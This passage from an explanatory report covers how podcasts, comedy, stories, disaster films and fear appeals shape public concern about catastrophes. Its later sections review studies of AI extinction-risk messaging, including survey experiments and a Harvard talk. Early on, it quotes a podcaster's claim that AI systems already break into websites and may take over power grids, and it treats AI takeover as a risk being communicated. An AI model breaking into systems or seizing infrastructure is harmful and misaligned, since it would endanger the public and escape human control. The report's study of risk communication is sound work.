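If a host's approval does raise trust in a guest, it can do the same for a later guest who argues the opposite. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. The arguments of a guest who warns of one raise this estimate by 3 points, and the host's obvious admiration adds another 4, bringing it to 17 percent. A week later, the host is just as warm toward a guest who calls the danger a fantasy. If this guest's arguments are equally strong and the host's warmth has the same effect, the estimate falls back to 10 percent.

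If the second guest's arguments are weaker and would lower the estimate by only 1 point, the listener ends at 12 percent. The host's warmth toward the two guests cancels out, leaving only the difference between their arguments. These figures are invented, and real listeners don't add up influences so neatly, but the example shows why the effect of a warning that depends mainly on a friendly host is easily undone. The warmth would not cancel out if the host invited guests from only one side, and his choice of guests could then matter more than anything he said to them.

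A listener who hears two guests give opposite messages about AI may think about the subject more often, even if their estimate of the danger doesn't change.

Joe Rogan's pandemic interviews with Osterholm and Malone show how one sympathetic host can bring very different messages to the same audience. On AI, Rogan has expressed both hope and alarm himself. In September 2026, he told the physicist Carlo Rovelli of his "crazy hope" that people would eventually hand government tasks over to AI, including "how we interact with other countries." He imagined that this might end all wars. In the same conversation, he called the prospect of AI taking over the world horrifying, as Scribner reported in *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars* (2026).

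Less than two weeks after that report, the celebrity news site RadarOnline published *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI* (West, 2026), which quoted a much more pessimistic Rogan talking to the comedian Sam Morril. Rogan compared the situation to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* and said, "I think we're in trouble." He said AI systems were already breaking into websites and asked what would happen when they took over the power grid.

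The two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, since a person can hope that AI will govern well and fear that it won't. Rogan was thinking aloud, which is much of his appeal. But a listener who adopted his view of AI could have left the first conversation thinking that AI might bring world peace, and the second thinking that it might cut off the electricity. No one seems to have measured whether either remark affected his audience.

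### Room for arguments, or nobody to check them

People disagree about whether long, friendly interviews leave listeners better informed. Supporters argue that a warning of catastrophe is usually a chain of claims, and that a guest with three hours can explain each step, say how sure they are of it, and answer objections. A guest who does not feel under attack may also admit doubts more readily. Many listeners want this detail. According to Coleman, 69 percent of people who get news from podcasts at least sometimes choose shows that mainly explain a topic in depth.

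The argument against long interviews is that a detailed explanation is useful only if it is right, and few hosts can tell. Chmel and colleagues cite a Pew finding that 77 percent of prominent news influencers have never worked for a news organization. Most also have no editor or fact-checker. Listeners who feel close to a host may check claims less carefully and may take the host's silence as agreement. Politeness can also hide disagreement among experts, so a confident guest who talks for three hours unopposed may seem to speak for the whole profession.

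The creator experiment only weakly supports the optimists. People who followed any of the three groups of creators became more knowledgeable about politics. Even followers of the nonpolitical creators did, so some of the gain probably came from spending more time on social media in general, and none of it came from long interviews.

Much of the disagreement is about which mistakes matter. Suppose a volcanologist makes 40 factual claims in a three-hour interview and gets 36 right. A listener who believes all of them learns nine true things for every false one, so by that measure the interview is very informative. But if one of the errors is that the volcano erupts every 600 years, when the real interval is closer to 60,000, the listener comes away understanding volcanoes much better but badly wrong about the danger, because the warning depends on that number. A hostile host who never asked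 about the number would not have corrected the error either.

A host can therefore be both friendly and useful. Asking "How do we know it's every 600 years?" is polite, and it gives a guest who is right a chance to show the evidence. Knowing which of the 40 claims to ask about is harder, and it depends more on preparation, like Kestin's before the Harvard talk, than on toughness.

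## Do jokes, stories and fear strengthen a warning or weaken it?

Stories and frightening messages usually make people more concerned about a danger. Jokes bring a warning to people who would otherwise miss it, but those people may decide that the comedian wasn't serious. All three are better at getting people to worry or talk than at getting them to do anything difficult. The effect of a single film or story often fades within weeks. Frightening warnings tend to work better when they also tell people what would reduce the danger.

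### "Only joking"

Message discounting means treating a message as not meant to inform or persuade because it came as a joke or entertainment. It differs from counterarguing, which means thinking up objections to a claim. Viewers who discount a comedian's warning about an asteroid may have listened closely and found nothing wrong with the argument, but they don't see a comedy routine as a reason to change their minds.

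In 2007, the communication researchers Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne published two experiments that measured how much people objected to a humorous message and how much they discounted it. In the first, 212 undergraduates each read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found their monologue funnier generally liked Maher more, paid closer attention and raised fewer objections, but they also discounted the message more. These were correlations, and students who already shared Maher's opinions probably found him funnier.

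In the second experiment, the researchers gave each of 204 undergraduates one of four versions of a message based on Chris Rock's comedy. The versions differed in how funny they were and whether they carried Rock's name. Students thought about the humorous and serious versions in comparable depth, but discounted the humorous ones more. At first the humorous versions were no more persuasive than the serious ones, but a week later they had become more persuasive.

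Psychologists call this delayed rise a sleeper effect. It can happen when a message comes with a reason to dismiss it, such as an untrustworthy source or, in this case, a joke. If people forget that reason before they forget the argument, or stop connecting the two, the argument gains influence.

Suppose a serious lecture about asteroids raises listeners' concern by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and 4 of those points remain a week later. A comedian makes the same argument, but listeners discount it as a joke, which removes 5 of the 6 points and leaves a rise of 1. A week later, the argument is still worth 4 points and discounting removes only 1, leaving a rise of 3. The comedian's effect has tripled but is still smaller than the lecture's. A sleeper effect can therefore restore some of the influence a warning loses when told as a joke, but this doesn't make joking the better way to deliver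 it.

Sleeper effects tend to be stronger when the arguments are strong and when people learn the reason for dismissing them only afterward. A comedy show rarely meets the second condition, because viewers know from the start that the host is a comedian. The 2007 result also comes from students who read one comedian's material on paper, so it is weak evidence that televised jokes become more persuasive over time.

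Later research has not found that humor reliably helps. Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, combined 89 studies because scholars still disagreed about whether humor helps or hurts persuasion. *From Punchlines to Punches* (2023), which combined 33 studies of political satire with 7,469 participants, found that satire had no overall persuasive advantage.

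Such averages can hide opposite reactions. The University of Miami's *Understanding the many uses of humor* (2026) describes Nick Carcioppolo's research, which used surveys and experiments to identify groups of people who were more or less open to persuasion through humor. He concluded that whether a humorous appeal works depends on its audience.

The experiments also often fail to separate the effect of humor from other differences between the messages. Miczo and Zhao, in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, reviewed 47 articles and found that most simply compared something funny with something unfunny. If a comic sketch about floods worries people less than a news report does, the reason may be the jokes, or it may be that the sketch left out the death toll.

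### Viewers who came to laugh

Humor's clearer advantage is the audience it reaches. The political scientist Matthew Baum argued in the early 2000s that talk shows inform people who avoid the news. Someone who tunes in for the jokes also hears about a foreign crisis, with no extra effort. Knowing a little about the crisis then makes ordinary news about it easier to follow, which researchers call the gateway effect.

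On the satirical program *The Colbert Report*, Stephen Colbert played a pompous conservative commentator. *The Impact of The Daily Show and The Colbert Report*, by Feldman, Leiserowitz and Maibach, found that viewers of the two shows were more likely than other people to follow news about science, technology and global warming. The difference was largest among people without a college education, according to Popular Science's *The Deadly Serious Problem That We Can Make Better With a Little Laughter*.

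If satire leads viewers to science news, it would produce that pattern, because better-educated people are more likely to follow science news already. But the finding is a correlation, and people who are curious about science may also prefer clever satire. The finding is also about attention, and a viewer can start following news about a danger without thinking the danger is any more likely.

Experiments provide better evidence that satire can change beliefs. Before they tested John Oliver's mock climate debate, Brewer and McKnight showed people climate segments from *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report*. *Watching The Daily Show and The Colbert Report makes people believe climate change is real* (Dolan, 2015) reports that the segments made viewers more certain that global warming was happening. Even if viewers discounted the segments as jokes, this evidently did not cancel out the message.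 However, these programs mocked people who denied the science. A comedian who mocks the scientist gives viewers the opposite cue, and these results offer no reason to think that such jokes help a warning.

Viewers may also misunderstand what a satirist means. In a 2009 study, Heather LaMarre and two colleagues found that conservatives were more likely than liberals to think that Colbert was only pretending to joke and meant what his character said. In *Assumptions About Science in Satirical News and Late-Night Comedy*, Feldman lists such misreadings among the limits of satire, along with its divisiveness and the difficulty of joking about a subject while conveying that it is serious.

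### How a story gets past objections

Psychologists call people "transported" when they become absorbed in a story, picturing the events, feeling for the characters and losing track of their surroundings. This could make a story persuasive because transported people have little attention left for objections. A story also doesn't look like an argument, so they may not think to argue back.

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published the best-known experiments in 2000. In some, people read about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with views the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. Labeling the story as fact or fiction made no difference. When asked to circle anything that rang false, more absorbed readers circled less.

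These results should worry anyone who wants the public to judge risks accurately. A vivid account of one murder doesn't show how often psychiatric patients kill strangers, but it still influenced what readers thought should be done about such patients. A moving story could presumably strengthen an unfounded warning as much as a sound one.

Emily Moyer-Gusé, one of the researchers behind the humor experiments, proposed in 2008 that entertainment persuades people by weakening several kinds of resistance, including counterarguing. She and Nabi tested this on 367 undergraduates, who watched either a television drama or a nonfiction program about unplanned teenage pregnancy. Viewers saw the drama as less of an attempt to persuade, and those who identified with its characters raised fewer objections. But viewers who were more absorbed in the plot raised more objections, contrary to the theory.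 Stories seem to reduce some resistance, but absorption alone may not explain why.

Guests in long interviews also tell stories. A researcher's account of the week they decided to quit may hold listeners' attention much as a drama does, but these experiments used scripted stories, not conversations.

### Disaster films and their audiences

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a breakdown of Atlantic currents abruptly brings on a new ice age. The film gave researchers a chance to study a catastrophe story with a mass audience. Anthony Leiserowitz, who now directs Yale University's program on climate communication, surveyed Americans before and after its release in May 2004. According to a summary of the project's funding on Grantome, he expected the film to change how likely and how severe people thought the effects of climate change were, and to make them think of climate change as abrupt instead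 of gradual.

Americans who had seen the film were more worried about global warming than those who had not. They also thought various harmful effects were more likely and were more inclined to act. But only about one adult in ten had seen it in a cinema, so it did not noticeably change national opinion.

The British filmgoers whom Lowe and colleagues surveyed also became more concerned, but afterward they thought extreme effects were less likely. The different methods may explain the conflict. Leiserowitz compared people who had seen the film with people who hadn't, and those who chose to see a film about climate disaster may already have been more worried. The British survey avoided that problem, but it mostly measured what people thought within minutes of the ending. Many British viewers had trouble telling the film's science from its fiction, so the wilder scenes may have made the real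 risk seem less believable.

In the 2021 Netflix satire *Don't Look Up*, two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy life on Earth. When they announce it on a cheerful morning show, the hosts joke throughout the interview. The director, Adam McKay, intended the comet as an allegory for climate change.

Merry and Payne's *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up* uses a survey of 2,045 Americans from April and May 2022. According to a University of Louisville report on their early results, about 23 percent of the sample had seen the film. These viewers rated how easily they could picture the events, whether they could imagine themselves in the scene and how mentally involved they were. The researchers averaged the three answers into an absorption score from 1 to 5.

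Viewers who scored 4 or more were more concerned about climate change than people who hadn't seen the film, more motivated to act, more supportive of climate policy and more confident that they could do something. But they were no more confident that cutting their own emissions would make a difference. Viewers who scored between 3 and 4 were less motivated to act than people who hadn't seen the film.

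Merry and Payne suggest that partly absorbed viewers can still argue with the film, and that only deep absorption prevents this. That is possible, but nobody assigned people to watch the film or to become absorbed in it, so those who already cared about climate change may have found it more absorbing. Strong Democrats had an average absorption score of 4.08, compared with 3.37 for weak Republicans.

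A survey by Potential Energy, a climate communication group, suggests that *Don't Look Up* divided its audience. Marshall and Lu, in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, report that watching the film made Democrats 1 percent more supportive of immediate government action and independents 9 percent more, but Republicans 15 percent less. They don't explain in their short summary how they separated the film's effect from differences between people who chose to watch it and people who didn't.

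Merry and Payne found that the more absorbed Republican viewers were, the more strongly they thought policymakers should follow climate scientists' advice. Both findings could be true. If most Republicans watched with irritation and a few became absorbed, support could fall among Republican viewers overall while rising among those few.

*Climate Fiction, Real Impact* describes a randomized experiment with 1,014 people, some of whom watched a climate-themed episode of the political drama *Madam Secretary*. The episode strengthened several beliefs and attitudes favorable to climate action. These gains generally shrank but were often still present seven to ten days later.

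In another experiment, Americans who were cautious or concerned about global warming, but not alarmed, read either a bleak short story about the future or a realistic one set in the present. Both stories increased worry and the belief that warming would cause more disasters and poverty, according to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate Fiction*. A month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant. The researchers expect longer works such as novels to have more lasting effects, and recommend repeating a message through different sources.

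### Fear needs a remedy

Many of the British filmgoers wanted to act on climate change but did not know how. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond in that position. According to Witte, people who hear a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore it.

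When a threat frightens people, they then judge whether a remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). If they believe both strongly enough, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or getting angry at the person who raised it. A listener who hears that a new virus will kill millions and that nothing can stop it may therefore switch to another podcast.

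Fear usually persuades people. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined 248 samples totaling more than 27,000 people in *Appealing to Fear* (2015) and found a fairly small average effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behavior. They found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired.

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and then measured what people did. Only six qualified. In these, a stronger threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high.

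Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people. Frightening messages worked better when they stated that the remedy was effective, for example that a vaccine is the best protection against tetanus. Telling people that they were capable of carrying out the remedy made no detectable difference.

People's confidence in themselves may still matter. Bigsby and Albarracín also summarize a 2014 meta-analysis by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues, who looked at whether people had actually become more confident rather than at what they had read. The table shows its results alongside the others.

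| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Outcome | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Frightening messages with milder or no messages | Attitudes, intentions and behavior | 0.29 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | The same, when the frightening message mentioned efficacy | Attitudes, intentions and behavior | 0.43 |
| Peters and colleagues | High with low threat, when efficacy was high | Behavior | 0.31 |
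| Peters and colleagues | High with low efficacy, when threat was high | Behavior | 0.71 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | More confidence in the remedy with no such increase | Intentions and behavior | 0.38 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | More confidence in the remedy and in oneself with no such increase | Intentions and behavior | 0.98 |

The largest effects each come from only six to eight comparisons, so their exact size is uncertain. They still suggest that self-confidence matters, but that a sentence like "you can easily do this" seldom creates it.

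Witte claims that frightening warnings work better when people believe they can do something effective about the threat, and that fear without this belief drives people into denial. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. A frightening message with no remedy seems more likely to have little effect than to do harm.

Most of this research concerns things people can do for themselves, such as getting a vaccination or using sunscreen, but few listeners could help deflect an asteroid or negotiate an arms treaty. If the results carry over, a guest who warns of such a disaster should explain why the proposed measure would work, even though somebody else would have to carry it out. An interviewer could help by asking "What would reduce this risk, and how do we know?" The health experiments don't show whether such an explanation would lead listeners to support the measure.

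### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested a frightening message on a much larger scale, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of 11 exercises or messages about climate change, or to a passage from a literary text. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about its consequences. Participants then reported their beliefs, their support for climate policies, and whether they would share a climate fact on social media.

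Participants ended with a tedious task, in which they could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree to be planted for each page completed. Participants finished 5.2 pages on average, and about half finished all eight.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points, the largest gain of any message, and increased it even among people who doubted climate change. But it reduced the number of trees people earned. It also reduced support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate. This last result is an exception to the finding that frightening messages don't backfire, and it occurred among the people it is most important to persuade.

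The drop in tree planting is less clearly a sign of despair. The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so some people may have run out of patience by the time they reached the numbers. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, five of the other messages increased tree planting, although some of the negative effects remained. The researchers also suggest that a message about an overwhelming problem may make planting one more tree seem pointless, as Witte's theory predicts, but they didn't test that explanation.

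The sharing result has limits too. Participants only said whether they would share, and they were asked about a fact on diet rather than the gloomy message itself. The fact was that giving up meat and dairy for two out of three meals a day could cut food-related emissions by 60 percent. A frightened podcast listener might also post about the danger and do nothing else about it, though each post could bring the warning to someone new.

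None of the 11 approaches had a large effect on beliefs or policy support. Making climate change feel closer to people's own lives strengthened belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Having people write a letter to a child to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change, raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. An exercise showing that people can achieve change together also increased policy support among those who at least moderately believed in climate change. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise.

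### Do repeated warnings wear people out?

Someone who hears about a new catastrophe every week may stop listening. Researchers have studied two possible reasons. People may lose trust after warnings that prove false, or they may tire of hearing about a real danger.

Tornadoes provide the best evidence on false alarms, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings have been followed by no tornado. Using data on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. This could be because people in areas with more false alarms had stopped taking shelter, but casualty figures don't show whether they had.

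Surveys of residents conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. In 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues reported four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, which found no link between a county's actual false alarms and whether people took shelter. Neither team found that people's impressions of how often warnings were false matched the real rate. In the 2019 paper, people who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

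Hurricane evacuations also suggest that people can forgive mistaken warnings. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 largely spared the areas under evacuation orders. The false alarms had little influence on whether residents said they would leave the next time.

Forecasters may be able to protect their credibility by stating probabilities, because a warm night doesn't mean that a forecast of a 30 percent chance of ice was wrong. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided each night whether to follow advice about salting a town's roads against ice. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they were told the probability of freezing. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not make them follow it more often.

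For the same reason, an expert who gives a 10 percent chance of a pandemic within a decade risks less credibility than one who announces that a pandemic is coming next year. But people soon learn whether a storm came, whereas after ten years without a pandemic they can't easily tell whether the expert exaggerated or the world was lucky.

Evidence that people tire of hearing about a real danger is also mixed. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming fell from 41 percent in 2007 to 25 percent in 2011, and some commentators blamed "climate fatigue." The warnings continued, but by 2017 the share had risen to 45 percent, so any fatigue was not permanent.

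The economy and politics probably explain more of the decline. Robert Brulle and colleagues examined American opinion from 2002 to 2010 and found that concern about climate change depended heavily on economic conditions and what politicians were saying. More media coverage was associated with more concern. A British survey of the same people in 2019 and June 2020 found that the pandemic had not reduced their concern about climate change, which counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers.

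People seem to tire of the news. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 40 percent said they sometimes or often avoided it, up from 29 percent in 2017, and many said it put them in a bad mood. People who avoid the news may still believe the dangers it reports are real. If so, repeated warnings reduce their attention more than their belief, and a comedy show may be one of the few places where they still hear about a catastrophe.

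### What entertainment changes most

Entertainment most reliably raises attention and concern, and frightening messages also make people more willing to pass on information. Entertainment doesn't consistently change how likely people think a catastrophe is. The same disaster film seemed to make the danger more believable in one country and less believable in another. Support for policies usually changes little, and sometimes falls among people who were already skeptical.

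How much these formats change what people do depends on how much effort the action takes. Shreedhar, Sabherwal and Maldonado (2024), in *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*, randomly assigned 1,085 British adults to different materials and found that a climate story video could increase real donations. Chmel and colleagues found that online creators raised their followers' giving to liberal causes. Both studies made it easy to give on the spot. Few experiments have followed people long enough to see whether a film or a frightening interview gets them to attend meetings, press politicians or change their habits for years. Nearly all of this evidence concerns dangers other than AI.

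## What have tests of AI-risk talks, videos and articles found?

People usually rate the danger of an AI catastrophe higher just after they read, watch or hear a warning about it. Randomized experiments support this for short written texts. The evidence on interviews comes from small before-and-after surveys, and no published test appears to have varied how a host treats someone who warns about AI.

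### The first tests of news clips and articles

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to inform the public about extinction risks, ran two early rounds of tests. In the first, in December 2022, ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands each read or watched one item. Before and after, they listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. Otto (2023) reports in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* that the average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. On average, 40 percent of a group named AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before, ranging from 26 to 64 percent depending on the item.

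Seven of the items were articles. The others were a video of Elon Musk's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears. On average, videos raised awareness by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. But three of the seven articles came from Dutch newspapers, so the gap could reflect a difference between the two countries rather than between video and print.

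The CNN report did unusually well. In a comment on Otto's summary, Jakub Kraus pointed out that about four and a half of its six minutes are an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. An article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects, so Kraus suspected that Barrat's smooth delivery mattered more than Hawking's fame. This guess rests on two items but fits the evidence that viewers pay close attention to a speaker's manner.

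In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again 50 per item, and also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Two items were television interviews with Stuart Russell on CNN and Gary Marcus on CNBC, both academics who wanted a pause in AI development.

| Item | Change in average estimate of extinction from AI | Change in average concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| CNN interview with Russell | +9 points | +1.5 |
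| CNBC interview with Marcus | +9 points | +1.3 |
| *The Economist* on stopping AI from "going rogue" | +8 points | +1.5 |
| *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | +11 points | +1.3 |
| *Time* article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | +4 points | +1.3 |
| Fox News article | +4 points | +0.9 |
| Fox News video of the White House's response | +8 points | +0.7 |

The interviews did about as well as the best of the other items. In both interview groups, 48 percent of people named AI for the first time or ranked it higher. The figure was also 48 percent for the article by Yudkowsky, who founded the institute Soares now heads and wanted AI development shut down, and about 30 percent for the two Fox items. Each group had only 50 people, so even the gap between 48 and 30 percent falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

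The Observatory thinks trust explains much of the difference between outlets. More than 80 percent of participants shown an item from CNN, CNBC, *Time* or *The Economist* had some trust in that outlet, compared with 55 to 62 percent for Fox. But the items also differed in content. The Fox video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, while the CNN and CNBC interviews gave an expert time to make the case. Longer items also tended to have larger effects, though the pattern was weak for videos and could also be due to differences in content.

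Neither round had a control group. People answered the same questions before and after a warning about AI, all within minutes, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. The measure of awareness also counted people who moved AI up their list but treated those who moved it down as unaffected, so random changes of mind would have increased measured awareness. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Peter Wildeford, another commenter, warned that its American users are unusually liberal and educated. The Observatory did not check whether the changes lasted. It recommended that others test podcasts and documentaries.

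### An hour at Harvard

Soares's talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 is the closest thing to a test of a long interview about AI risk. He first spent about 13 minutes summarizing the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised the objections collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

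About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered the survey before the event and 113 answered it afterward. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people, whose average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

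Sixty-one percent of people did not change their estimate, a third raised it and 7 percent lowered it. Matched answers let researchers count how many people moved in each direction, which they could not do with the Munk Debate vote.

The people who knew least about the subject moved most.

| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
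|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All the groups started with similar estimates, so newcomers did not simply have more room to move. They had probably heard fewer of the arguments before, and they may also have been more easily swayed by a confident speaker. Their confidence in their own estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. That may be right, but people carried along by a persuasive talk would also feel surer of themselves.

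No self-described expert gave a higher estimate afterward, and two of the ten gave a lower one. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could draw more from the objections, such as the one about language models learning from human writing, but ten people are too few to tell. Even if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who had heard "a great deal" (22 percent), there would be about an 8 percent chance that none of the ten would do so. Participants also reported their earlier familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much they thought they had known.

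The audience's average estimate rose even though Kestin raised objections. Research on persuasion would predict this when a speaker answers the objections, but the survey can't show whether Kestin's questions made the increase larger or smaller. To find out, the organizers needed a similar audience that heard Soares without the objections. A survey between the talk and the conversation would also have helped, by showing whether estimates rose during the talk and then fell during the questioning, or kept rising.

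The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Nearly all the matched respondents already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because the talk annoyed or bored them, the matched answers overstate its effect. The two people on stage also wrote the paper, and one of them had written the book. Readers can see these problems in the paper's tables and methods, but a study by people with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

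### What happens with a control group

Randomized experiments avoid some of these problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening sentences, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups given headlines all read similar prose.

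The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome, so someone who came to see AI as more powerful could give a higher rating without expecting a disaster. The researchers recognized this problem and asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments.

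They mainly tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The larger third experiment did not find this difference. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

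In these experiments, the complaint did not hold for individual readers, who can easily worry about two things at once. But talk shows and legislatures have limited time, so an hour on extinction could still displace an hour on biased hiring software, even if it did not reduce anyone's concern about bias.

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student who published as Johanna tested the effect of an article's tone. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, one that moved from fear to hope, or no article. All three articles explained how powerful AI could lead to catastrophe, but the hopeful one emphasized promising work to prevent it.

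The frightening article raised ratings of the risk most. About 9 percent of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high," compared with 2 percent of the control group. Readers found it less credible than the others, which reduced its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they were more likely to think that regulation would work. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest among readers of the frightening article.

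This resembles the research on fear and efficacy in that believing in a remedy can increase support for a policy as much as extra fear does. Johanna warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so a feature other than tone could explain an article's effect.

Hou, Hao and colleagues used longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as "how they think," changes readers' opinions of it, and found that the wording made little difference. They also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, and excluded anyone who failed a reading test.

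After reading the packet, people thought much worse of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. It was unclear whether their views changed on the possibility of humans losing control of AI, which is central to most warnings of extinction. The experiment may have been too small to detect a change, especially since the questions about control differed before and after the reading. A warning can also make readers dislike AI more without convincing them of its specific prediction. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers before and after the packet but didn't compare them with those of the 718 participants who read neutral texts, so this part of the experiment has the same weakness as the Observatory's tests.

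### Extinction first, or jobs first?

People who want stricter rules for AI disagree about whether to lead with the risk of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by researchers at the Seismic Foundation and two other organizations, argues against it because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no experience of anything like an AI takeover. To make AI a more important political issue, the paper recommends talking about jobs and children, which people already worry about.

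The paper also considers an obvious counterexample, the nuclear war drama *The Day After*. It credits the film with affecting public opinion, which is more than Fiske's review found. It explains this exception by pointing out that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, since people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities.

To test its advice, the foundation surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each of the 15 questions showed four random messages, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important.

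Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they ranked fourth of six.

These scores measure which messages people prefer, and a message can rank last and still change minds. Nobody measured respondents' beliefs before and after, or whether they signed or wrote anything. Each theme had only three messages, so one low-scoring message can pull down the average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality.

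The foundation's focus groups are a further reason to doubt that messages should lead with jobs. Participants cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A compelling message about jobs can therefore lead people to sign up for a course instead of calling their representative.

The case for leading with extinction is that different dangers need different remedies. A law that keeps children away from chatbots would not stop a company from building a system that nobody can control. Voters worried only about jobs might be satisfied with unemployment benefits. If the warning is right, it is also in people's interest to hear it plainly. The Harvard and Observatory results give this case limited support, because they suggest that many people who sit through the argument take it more seriously. They don't show that extinction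 is a better opening than jobs, because neither test included a message about jobs.

The two sides are therefore relying partly on evidence about different questions. The foundation's survey is better evidence about what will get an uninterested person's attention. For a guest who already has an hour of airtime, it matters more that extinction headlines increased concern about extinction without reliably reducing concern about anything else. Johanna's results suggest that the choice may also depend on the policy, since fear helped most with a pause and had no clear advantage for regulation.

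A third approach uses both in sequence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing a recent incident, then future catastrophes, and finally the rules that could prevent them. Engagious ran the tests in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

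### Whose warning, and in what medium?

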